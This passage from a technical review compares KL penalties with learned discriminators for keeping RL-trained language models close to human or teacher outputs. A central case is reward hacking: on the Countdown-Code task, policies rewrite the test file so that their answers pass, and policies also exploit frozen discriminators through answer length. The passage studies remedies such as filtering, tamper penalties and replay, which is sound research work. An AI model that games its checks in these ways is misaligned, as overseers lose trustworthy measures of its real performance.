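On stories, a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to human writing but reduced the gain in win rate. Even at $\beta = 0.01$, the stories were further from the human ones than VARL's. A much larger $\beta$ would have pulled them towards the SFT model, whose stories were less like human ones than the original Llama model's. The reference model therefore limits what even a strong KL penalty can achieve on this task.

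### Tokens and whole outputs

Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak because it constrains individual tokens rather than whole outputs. They add that a hacked answer can reuse many tokens and local patterns from the SFT model, which keeps its divergence low.

But the token terms add up to the divergence between whole outputs. If the reference model hacks 10% of the time and the policy always hacks, the total divergence is at least $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, no matter how many tokens the two kinds of answer share. This minimum is low because the reference model already hacks fairly often. Spread over 500 tokens, it would be less than 0.005 nats per token.

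The explanation is stronger when applied to the gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the correct gradient weights each token by the log ratios of that token and all later ones. The incomplete version, which Tang and Munos found in common training software, uses only the token's own log ratio. If a policy stops searching early, as the reference model also often does, and then writes files unlike the reference model's, the incomplete version discourages writing those files but not stopping early. If Damani and colleagues used such software, their penalty was weaker than its coefficient suggests.

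The KL penalty applied to every token, including the reasoning, so it discouraged the longer searches that solving a puzzle may require. VARL's discriminator was given only the files, which left the reasoning free to change.

### The price of hacking

The strength of the penalty is a simpler explanation. Suppose the reference model hacks 10% of the time, a hack always passes, and an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time. Hacking then earns 0.8 more reward on average than an honest attempt. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty for always hacking is only 0.023.

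If the policy can change how often it hacks but not how good it is at arithmetic, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{0.8/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of hacks. At $\beta=0.01$ the exponential is $e^{80}$, so the policy hacks practically every time. Any $\beta$ below about 0.15 gives a hacking rate above 96%, and holding it to 20% requires a $\beta$ near 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar balance for RLVR with an unreliable check. When the check favours bad answers on average, even a tiny $\beta$ prevents a complete collapse into them, but their share approaches 100% as $\beta$ shrinks.

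The SFT model in the experiment showed little hacking, so a 10% hacking rate may be too high for the reference model. If the reference rate is 1%, a policy that always hacks has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, and a $\beta$ of about 0.25 is enough to hold hacking to 20%. That is still 25 times the largest value tested. The conclusion would also hold if the KL gradient were incorrect. GRPO's usual $K_3$ term in the loss has the gradient of forward KL, and with $\beta=0.01$ it would leave hacking at about 99% in the 10% example.

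The sweep therefore doesn't show that a stronger KL penalty would fail to prevent hacking. Shah and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics, so there is precedent for stronger penalties. However, a strong penalty would also limit improvement at arithmetic. In the example, the reference model's outputs are 10% hacks, 18% correct solutions and 72% failures. If the policy can change all three shares, the best policy at $\beta=1$ restrains hacks to 18%, but only 33% of its outputs are correct solutions and 49% are failures.

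In theory, a weaker penalty should have done better than it did. A hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's ratio of 10 to 18. Hacks should therefore make up 36% of passing answers for any $\beta$ above zero, but the actual rates were far higher. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for gaps of this kind.

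Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication questions with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training with GRPO reduced this share to about 3% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every question, but raised it to roughly 79% when the same wrong answer was accepted for every question. The network uses the same weights for all the questions, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes it more likely on the others, and penalising it makes it less likely. When they gave every question its own copy of the network, the difference between shared and question-specific wrong answers disappeared.

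Rewriting the test works for every puzzle, while each correct expression works for only one or a few, so every successful hack can reinforce all the others. Li and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the results on Countdown-Code, but they haven't tested it on large language models.

They also varied the KL penalty. In the case where training had nearly eliminated the wrong answers, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 brought them back to their original share and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. A strong penalty restores the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers, even when training would have improved on it.

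### Why the discriminator changed the incentive

If a policy always hacks, a well-trained discriminator scores each hack at $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or about 0.09, because a tenth of the demonstrations contain one. Honest solutions score close to 1 because the policy never produces them. Even if only one honest attempt in five succeeds, honest attempts earn about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.09 for hacks, so the incentive reverses without any coefficient to tune.

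The score for hacking recovers as hacking becomes rarer. If the policy's success rate doesn't change, hacking and honest attempts earn equal rewards when 24% of attempts are hacks. If the policy learns to solve 80% of the puzzles it attempts honestly, that share falls to 12%. With perfect arithmetic, it falls to 10%, the same share as in the demonstrations.

VARL's rate of 1% is lower than this theory predicts. At that rate, hacks would be rarer in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator would score them at about 0.91 and encourage more of them. Damani and colleagues' explanation therefore accounts for a fall from a high rate of hacking to 10%, but not the further fall to 1%. The rate may have been lower because the policy started from an SFT model that rarely hacked, or because the discriminator also trained on stored outputs from earlier in the run, which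 would have included hacks from the brief rise in hacking. The run was also short, at roughly 117 updates of 128 puzzles each, and longer training might have brought some hacking back.

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the result of the check instead of multiplying the two. This made little difference on program repair. Fixes close to the original program tend to look human-written, so the discriminator pushed the policy towards small edits either way. Addition did much worse on Countdown-Code, because a hack that the discriminator detected still earned the full reward for passing the check.

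The effect can be large in this example. Suppose the discriminator judges only whether an answer hacks, and again assume that 20% of honest attempts succeed. With addition, the rewards balance when 90% of attempts are hacks, because a hack then earns $1+0.1$ and an honest attempt averages $0.2+0.9$, both 1.1. The table compares this with the other rewards under the same assumptions. These are calculated equilibria, not experimental results.

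| Reward | Share of attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 100% |
| Check with KL penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | Almost 100% |
| Check with KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 99.7% |
| Check with KL penalty, $\beta=0.3$ | 62% |
| Check with KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 20% |
| Check plus discriminator | 90% |
| Check times discriminator | 24% |

Multiplication has a drawback on hard tasks. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, they all earn zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt about correctness or style.

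### Full stories or summaries

VARL's results also depend on what the discriminator reads. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text of the stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, which is an easy cue. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and the judge's reward was lower than with summaries. If the policy's stories are too long, shorter ones earn more until the policy overshoots and makes them too short, and then longer ones earn more.

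The summaries removed this cue and focused on plot, character and tone. They also brought some of the designers' judgement into the reward, because the designers wrote the summary prompt to cover plot holes and clichés as well as neutral description. Some of VARL's gain on stories may come from this choice of features, which has no equivalent in a KL penalty.

### Simpler ways to stop the hack

On Countdown-Code, designers could run the original test and ignore the one the model returns. Damani and colleagues included this as an upper limit on performance, because the experiment stands in for tasks that have no trustworthy test. But some remedies don't need a perfect test, and Khalifa and colleagues tried several on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

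Removing every hacked demonstration before SFT worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any method tested. This requires a reliable check of the demonstrations, but only once. Such filtering might not be enough for the 3-billion-parameter model in the VARL experiment, which had learned to hack without any demonstrations.

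Another remedy was to reduce the reward whenever the model tampered with a file, which software can detect by comparing the returned files with the originals. This brought hacking below 20% while accuracy kept improving. Telling the model not to edit the test also suppressed hacking, but accuracy fell to zero with the stricter of two warnings.

A loophole that works everywhere should be fixed first. Li and colleagues compared two corrections to their checker that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Accuracy after training was 99% when the correction removed the one wrong answer that worked for every question, and 91% when it removed scattered wrong answers. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

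### Scale, demonstrators and related results

The models in the KL comparison had 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might find hacks that leave both files looking normal, which would give the discriminator less to detect. The discriminator also puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, so a policy could plan a hack there, or reason in a way no person would, without losing reward.

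On Countdown-Code, the discriminator kept the policy close to answers from o4-mini, not from people. The result shows that a discriminator can suppress behaviour that is rare in its demonstrations, whoever wrote them. Only the program repair and story tasks test how closely the policy matches human answers. The abstract listed for ICML 2026 covers only those two tasks and leaves out reward hacking.

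Related work gives mixed evidence on KL penalties. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that search for loopholes in systems of rules, and found that a KL anchor changed their behaviour only slightly. In the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues described earlier, which used a language model judge, a KL penalty helped, but gradient regularisation helped more. Neither study included a discriminator trained on demonstrations. A closer test of VARL would repeat the Countdown-Code sweep with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1 and report accuracy alongside hacking.

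## Keeping a discriminator useful while the policy changes

VARL's discriminator apparently learned to recognise hacks soon after they appeared. Correcting hacks this way depends on how fast the discriminator learns relative to the policy. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discriminator can become too strong, or stay too weak, to give a useful reward.

### Too strong, too weak and always moving

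If a discriminator is too strong, it recognises everything the policy writes, and the rewards can become nearly equal. Suppose it gives one answer a 1% chance of being human and another 0.1%. GAIL's reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is 0.010 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so the policy gains almost nothing by improving. The AIRL reward still separates the two by 2.3, but it may rank them wrongly if the discriminator has merely memorised its training examples. A discriminator that is too weak scores everything near 0.5, so its rewards also give the policy little guidance.

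Each update of the discriminator also changes the reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The target distribution is 80% A and 20% B, while the policy produces 20% A and 80% B. The log-ratio reward is then higher for A by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. If the policy overshoots to 95% A, the updated reward is higher for B by 1.56. A policy that takes large steps can keep swinging between A and B in this way.

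These problems were worse for the text-generating adversarial networks of the late 2010s. An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient with respect to each pixel, but words are discrete, so researchers had to use reinforcement learning with one noisy score for a whole text. The generators were weak, so their text was easy to recognise, and it tended to lose variety. In 2018, Massimo Caccia and colleagues found that ordinary models trained to predict text did better on quality and variety together once their sampling randomness was tuned. Today's language models start much closer to human text, so a discriminator has a harder task and can give more informative rewards.

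### Freezing the discriminator

Training the discriminator once and then freezing it would keep the reward from changing. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, their work on generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a student model to resemble a teacher that provides text but no probabilities. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, so the experiment is about staying close to another model rather than to people.

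GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score $d$. It receives the teacher's answer and a student's answer to the same prompt, and minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(d(y_{\text{teacher}})-d(y_{\text{student}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The student's reward is $d(y_{\text{student}})$. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score is the log of the ratio of teacher to student probability, plus a constant for each prompt. In their example, if a pair contains one A and one B, the odds that the teacher wrote A are $0.8\times0.8$ to $0.2\times0.2$, or 16 to 1. Ideally, A's score exceeds B's by the log of these odds. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, which removes the constant, so the pairwise loss gives the student the same incentive as the AIRL reward.

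Chi and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator by fine-tuning a student on the teacher's answers, training a discriminator on that student's outputs, and then using the discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

Training with the updated discriminator still made the student's answers longer. On prompts from the training source, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 345 before training and 320 after SFT. The teacher's averaged 329. Chi and colleagues chose checkpoints partly for acceptable answer length, which may have excluded worse cases. The discriminator judged complete answers, so GAD answers shared fewer short word sequences with the teacher's than SFT answers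 did. An automatic judge nevertheless rated the GAD answers higher.

A frozen discriminator also failed when the target was human speech. In *GLARE*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to continue transcripts of real meetings. The discriminator learned to rank the actual continuation above several written by the current policy, and the reward combined its score with a KL penalty. When they froze the discriminator, the policy's continuations came to score higher than the human ones, and training collapsed.

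Evaluators preferred GLARE, trained with a discriminator that kept learning, to SFT in 62% of comparisons for usefulness and 69% for human-likeness. They preferred it to the real continuation in only 28% for usefulness and 17% for human-likeness. The evaluators saw a summary of what had actually happened, so their ratings of human-likeness partly reflect whether the model reached a similar outcome.

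### Starting in balance

Chi and colleagues found that both the student and the discriminator need a warm-up. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method and 49.2 with SFT alone, on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o. Skipping SFT before the adversarial phase lowered the full method's score to 49.7, which they attribute to the discriminator easily telling the student's answers from the teacher's. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, no better than SFT alone.

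Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. GLARE's discriminator is less than half the size of its policy, partly to keep it from improving faster than the policy. The evidence for that choice comes from comparing training losses, which fell faster with a larger discriminator, rather than the resulting policies.

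In GAD and GLARE, the only reward comes from the discriminator. They show that a discriminator can train a policy to resemble its target, but they don't test whether it can keep the policy close to that target when the policy is also trained on another reward.

### Waiting for the policy to catch up

Wu and colleagues tested this in live music. Their policy chooses a chord token for every sixteenth note, knowing only the melody and chords played so far. After learning to predict chords from recorded pairs of melodies and chords, it trains by PPO on the reward

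$$R=R_{\text{coherence}}+R_{\text{rules}}+R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The coherence reward comes from models trained to distinguish real melody–chord pairs from mismatched ones. The rules penalise invalid notation, long silences, early endings and repeated chords. The adversarial reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the output of a discriminator that reads the whole chord sequence but not the melody. The method is called generative adversarial post-training (GAPT).

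For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to a discriminator output of about 0.63, and a perfect match would give 0.5, so the discriminator trains only when its scores for the policy's chords are too high. This keeps the reward stable between discriminator updates, and if the policy exploits a weakness in the frozen discriminator, the rising reward triggers another update. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 67 times, 40 of them in the first 200.

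Label smoothing also limits the discriminator's confidence by replacing its training targets of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With those targets, an ideal discriminator's output would stay between 0.05 and 0.95, and the adversarial reward would stay between 0.05 and 3.0.

The table shows results on test songs and on songs from a dataset not used to train the policy. Harmony is the share of melody notes that belong to the chord being played, and diversity is the Vendi score. ReaLchords is an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator.

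| Training | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| PPO, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| PPO with discriminator (GAPT) | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO, no discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
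| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity and did not reduce harmony. Over three training seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator (standard deviation 1.5) and 20.9 without it (1.1). Harmony averaged 0.497 with it (0.017) and 0.477 without it (0.001), a difference that could be due to chance. GRPO lost even more diversity without the discriminator, and adding it raised diversity by almost 10 points.

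A model can match the human diversity score without writing human-like chords, because chords that clash with the melody also count as variety. This is why the model trained only by imitation produced more varied chords than people did. Harmony remained far below the human level in every case, partly because people who write chords for a finished song know the whole melody.

Both PPO policies had a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$. Wu and colleagues call the KL constraint insufficient, but they report no stronger setting. At this weight, 100 nats of divergence reduces the reward by only 0.1, while the discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for a perfect match. The experiment therefore shows what a discriminator adds to a very weak penalty. The reference model was also unusual because it had access to the entire melody, including notes the policy had not yet received. Earlier work had found that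 anchoring to an ordinary imitation model did not produce a good live accompanist.

### Playing with musicians

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems, without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT had the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician said it "catches my key and chord changes faster".

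In these sessions, GAPT scored 11.8 on diversity and 0.467 on harmony, ReaLchords scored 9.8 and 0.462, and imitation alone scored 12.5 and 0.448. The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacked a discriminator. ReaLchords also trained on less data and had no entropy bonus, so we can't tell from these sessions how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

Tests with a simulated partner help to fill this gap. When the policies played with a model that improvised melodies, the discriminator raised diversity from 5.7 to 12.9 and harmony from 0.540 to 0.648. Imitation alone scored higher on both, at 18.1 and 0.650. Wu and colleagues suggest that the partner, which had been trained to accommodate others, kept the imitation-only policy in familiar situations. That policy lost its advantage when it played with people.

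### What the discriminator could not replace

Wu and colleagues also varied the weights of the three rewards. Doubling the coherence weight barely changed the results on the test songs. Doubling the discriminator weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity. This discriminator doesn't take the melody as input, so rewarding a policy too heavily for resembling the data can make it follow the melody less closely.

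Removing the rule penalties led to reward hacking. The policy generated sequences with invalid notation, such as chords that did not follow the required pattern of a start and then a hold. The discriminator did not prevent this, even though human data contains no such sequences, possibly because the adversarial reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, never falls below zero. If the discriminator assigns a sequence zero probability of being human, the policy loses only that reward and can make up for it with a higher coherence score. A rule is better for faults that software can check exactly, and restoring the single penalty for invalid sequences fixed the problem, with harmony of 0.488 and diversity of 25.1.

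A discriminator that read the melody as well as the chords did worse, with harmony of 0.467 and diversity of 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra input helped it memorise particular training pairs. More information can thus improve a discriminator's performance on its training data while making it less useful as a reward.

### Comparing answers in pairs

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a discriminator that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. Its method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), trains one language model both to answer questions and, as a "critic", to tell its own answers from an expert's. Like GAD, RARO uses no reward besides the critic's verdicts and a weak KL penalty.

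In the simplest version, the discriminator labels a single answer as the expert's or the policy's, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the label is "expert" and 0 otherwise. As the policy improves, the label approaches a random guess. A discriminator that outputs a probability would then give every answer the same score, but yes-or-no labels reward a random half of the answers, so the policy learns from noise.

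RARO shows the discriminator the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and lets it choose one as the expert's or declare a tie. The rewards for the mathematics tasks are as follows.

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The discriminator does best to declare a tie unless it is at least 55% sure which answer is the expert's. In training, it settled on a tie for about 70% of pairs. Allowing ties removes the randomness from the rewards for equally good answers, which then all earn 0.6. Pairing also helps by giving the discriminator something to compare the policy's answer with.

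Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing. In their version of Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations come from GPT-5. DeepMath is a broad set of mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations are about 40,000 human poems, and GPT-5 judges whether the model's poem is better than the human one. The table gives accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath, and the model's win rate against the human poems for poetry.

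| Task and model size | SFT | Best other method without a checker | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed nearly as well as training with an automatic check, and the model learned to try combinations and reject those that failed. The DeepMath result needs careful interpretation because the demonstrations are just the correct final answers, so a discriminator that compares the model's answer with the demonstration is close to checking it. Poems have no correct answer to compare against, and RARO's win rate on poetry was about four times that of SFT. But GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and fit to the prompt, and nobody measured whether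 they had become more like human ones.

The discriminator was still useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the discriminator to choose between them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

They removed parts of the method one at a time from the smallest DeepMath model to find out which ones mattered. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points.

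| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and discriminator | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Single answers instead of pairs | 36.9% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9% |
| No stored answers | 35.4% |

Without reasoning or stored answers, RARO did no better than SFT. A discriminator that could not reason eventually called every pair a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. When the discriminator judged single answers instead of pairs, the policy's reward fluctuated much more. Varying the discriminator's reward for a tie between 0.52 and 0.60 changed validation accuracy by only about 1 point. Training on poetry was less stable even with every component, and the rewards of the policy and the discriminator oscillated while quality gradually improved.

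### Remembering old mistakes

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can lose its ability to recognise earlier ones. The policy can then return to an old exploit and switch to another once the discriminator has relearned it. Cai and colleagues draw half of the discriminator's training pairs from a replay buffer of all past answers, and they observed this problem when they removed the buffer. The discriminator's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and eventually this discriminator, too, rated every comparison a tie. VARL's discriminator also trains on stored outputs.

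Ma and colleagues studied replay on its own by adding it to GAD. Half of each discriminator batch came from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, which covered the last 16 steps. The replayed comparisons replaced new ones, so the amount of discriminator training stayed the same. The student still learned only from its current answers.

In the A and B example, suppose recent students produced each kind half the time. The discriminator's mixture of old and new student answers then contains 35% A, and the reward for A over B falls from 2.77 to 2.01. The reward is still higher for A, but it reacts less to the latest policy.

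Replay also introduces a bias. If the student now matches the teacher exactly, with 80% A, but the pool still contains 50% A, the mixture has 65% A. The reward then favours A by 0.77, which gives the student an incentive to overshoot. This bias soon disappears in a pool that covers only 16 steps, but it could last longer in a buffer that keeps everything, as RARO's does.

Replay improved on plain GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three automatic judges and four sets of prompts. The average gains were between 1 and 2 points on the parity scale. The combinations share prompts and models, so the 24 results are not independent. In one run, replay reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance, from six to one.

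In the same run, the discriminator under plain GAD picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. If the student had imitated the teacher perfectly, the figure would have been about 50%. Training can therefore be stable and improve the student long before it matches the teacher.

### What a discriminator costs

A KL penalty needs a frozen reference model and one pass through it for each output. It needs no more demonstrations after SFT, but a discriminator needs them throughout training. GAD, RARO and GLARE compare answers to the same prompt, so every training prompt must have a demonstration. GAPT's discriminator takes only chords as input, without the melody, so the policy could in principle train on melodies that nobody has set to chords.

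A discriminator also takes more memory than a reference model of the same size, because training a network usually requires about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen copy. For 7 billion parameters, that is about 112 gigabytes instead of 14. RARO avoids most of this extra memory by using one network as both policy and discriminator, while GLARE trains only small added sets of weights in its discriminator.

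Cai and colleagues made the closest comparison of running time, using the same KL penalty and hardware for RARO and RLVR. On Countdown, a training step took 310 seconds with RARO and 270 with RLVR. On DeepMath, it took 330 seconds with RARO and 250 with RLVR. RARO also needed more steps, since its discriminator had to learn what a good answer was. GAPT's discriminator added less work, with only 67 updates for every 1,000 policy updates.

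GAPT, RARO and GAD all keep a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so their discriminators add computation without replacing the penalty. None of the three studies reports testing a stronger penalty, which would have required no extra computation per step.

Methods that use less compute can also learn from the difference between a policy and its target. Chen and colleagues collected the student's answers once, before any training, and used DPO to make the teacher's answers more likely than these. They measured a training time of about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter student, compared with about 40 hours for GAD. Their method matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons.

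Their comparison data stayed fixed, but training did not fail as it did with GAD's frozen discriminator. In DPO, the student never searches for new answers that a fixed scorer might overrate. Replacing the student's old answers with newer ones partway through training lowered the scores by up to 1.7 points, probably because the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. This approach assumes that the target is better than the policy, which is reasonable for a small student learning from GPT-5-Chat, but less so for a strong model learning from ordinary human writing.

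## How a policy exploits a discriminator

A discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's outputs. This may be something the designers care about, such as small edits to a program, or an accident of how they collected the data. The policy may learn to copy the accident. If it can't, the discriminator may stop giving useful rewards.

### Cues unrelated to the task

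Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to handle blocks, using camera images. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a hand controller. In one task the arm had to lift a red block, and the score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which the task was complete. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165, but only about 30 when the researchers added two blocks irrelevant to the task.

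The discriminator had memorised the blocks' positions at the start of each demonstration. New episodes began with the blocks elsewhere, so it could distinguish these episodes from demonstrations perfectly, whatever the arm did. As a test, the researchers started training episodes from the recorded positions, and the policy did much better.

This problem gets worse as the policy improves. Clumsy movements distinguish an early policy from the demonstrator, but once the policy moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant differences remain for the discriminator to use.

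A policy can control the length of its answers, but not where the blocks start. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used the PARED method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had answered the same prompts once for adults and once for children. The discriminator received eight features of each answer: another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics, and its length.

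In one experiment, the researchers fitted this discriminator once and froze it. The policy started from an SFT model, and its answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, the discriminator scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen policy answer only 7.6% of the time (this percentage is the AUC, and chance is 50%). A separate judge preferred the policy's answers to the original model's in 58.1% of decided comparisons, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

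The discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations, and it extended this trend to answers far longer than the average demonstration. When the researchers kept updating it, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end and the win rate reached 85.8%. Updating doesn't always remove a length cue, as the swings in length with VARL's full-text stories showed.

### Restricting what the discriminator can use

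Designers can remove a cue once they know about it. When the discriminator's features excluded length, PARED won 83.7% of comparisons with the discriminator frozen and 84.6% with it updated, so removing one feature eliminated most of the harm from freezing. But the discriminator then puts no direct pressure on length.

In the block-lifting task, the discriminator had to see where the red block was, so removing positions from its input was not an option. Żołna and colleagues instead collected the first ten frames of demonstrations and of the policy's episodes. Little has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets is probably irrelevant to the task. With $G$ for GAIL's usual objective, their discriminator maximises

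$$G(\text{all frames})-\mathbb{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames}\ge\tfrac12\big]\;G(\text{early frames}).$$

Whenever the discriminator identifies the source of early frames at least half the time, the second term trains it to be less accurate on them. With this change the policy scored about 180 despite the extra blocks, better than the human demonstrators. The method also needed random distortions of the images, such as changes in brightness, and the score was about 10 without them. It works only for differences that appear in the early frames. Such examples would be harder to find for language models, because an essay has no opening stretch in which nothing relevant has happened.

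Żołna and colleagues also ended the policy's episodes soon after it began to succeed. Success then remained more common in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could keep using it to distinguish them from the policy's episodes. This was the improvement in the version of GAIL that reached 165, but it was not enough once the extra blocks were present.

A more general remedy limits how much information the discriminator receives. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, used an encoder $E$ to turn each input $x$ into a random code $z$, and let the discriminator see only the code. Training enforces

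$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]\le I_c,$$

where $r$ is a standard normal distribution. At a limit of zero, every input would produce the same distribution of codes and the discriminator would learn nothing. Identifying the source every time takes $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, if both sources are equally common. The researchers set the limit at 0.5, so the discriminator could never become perfect.

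The bottleneck was tested on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single recording of a person. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians. The last column shows policies trained on a hand-designed reward for following the recording.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with bottleneck | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
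| Dance | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Running | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck mattered most when the demonstration was a 64-by-64-pixel video. Training with the bottleneck taught the character to run, but training with plain GAIL did not.

However, a bottleneck limits only the amount of information, so a tight limit could favour an irrelevant cue if it is easier to use than the relevant ones. Żołna and colleagues raise this objection to general-purpose regularisation, and found that one such method, spectral normalisation, still failed when the extra blocks were present. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more selective penalty, which favours features whose relation to the expert label stays the same across conditions.

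### Recognising the writer instead of the quality

If one author writes all the demonstrations, a discriminator can learn to recognise that author. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, encountered this problem when they used demonstrations from GPT-4 to train two much smaller models, GPT-2 to be harmless and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be helpful. A discriminator might pick up GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting, and rewarding those would do little for harmlessness or helpfulness. They expect the problem to be worse after SFT, because the policy has already learned some of the desired behaviour and more of the remaining differences are superficial.

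A control experiment with PARED's features suggests how large this effect can be. A discriminator that compared GPT-5.1's demonstrations with GPT-OSS-20B's answers had an AUC of 87.5%. The AUC was only 67.6% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. Much of the first discriminator's ability to tell the sets apart may have come from the difference between the two models.

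Sun and van der Schaar address this by leaving the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so the differences mostly reflect what fine-tuning taught it. They then used the discriminator's score to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, without training the model further. Separate public reward models scored these choices higher than those made by discriminators trained directly on GPT-4's text.

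They also asked GPT-4 to compare the answers their discriminator chose with ordinary SFT answers, and with answers chosen by a reward model trained on preference data. The table shows how often the discriminator's choices won, tied or lost.

| Task | Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Preference reward model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
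| Helpfulness | SFT | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Preference reward model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations as well as judging the answers, so a preference for its own style may have inflated these results.

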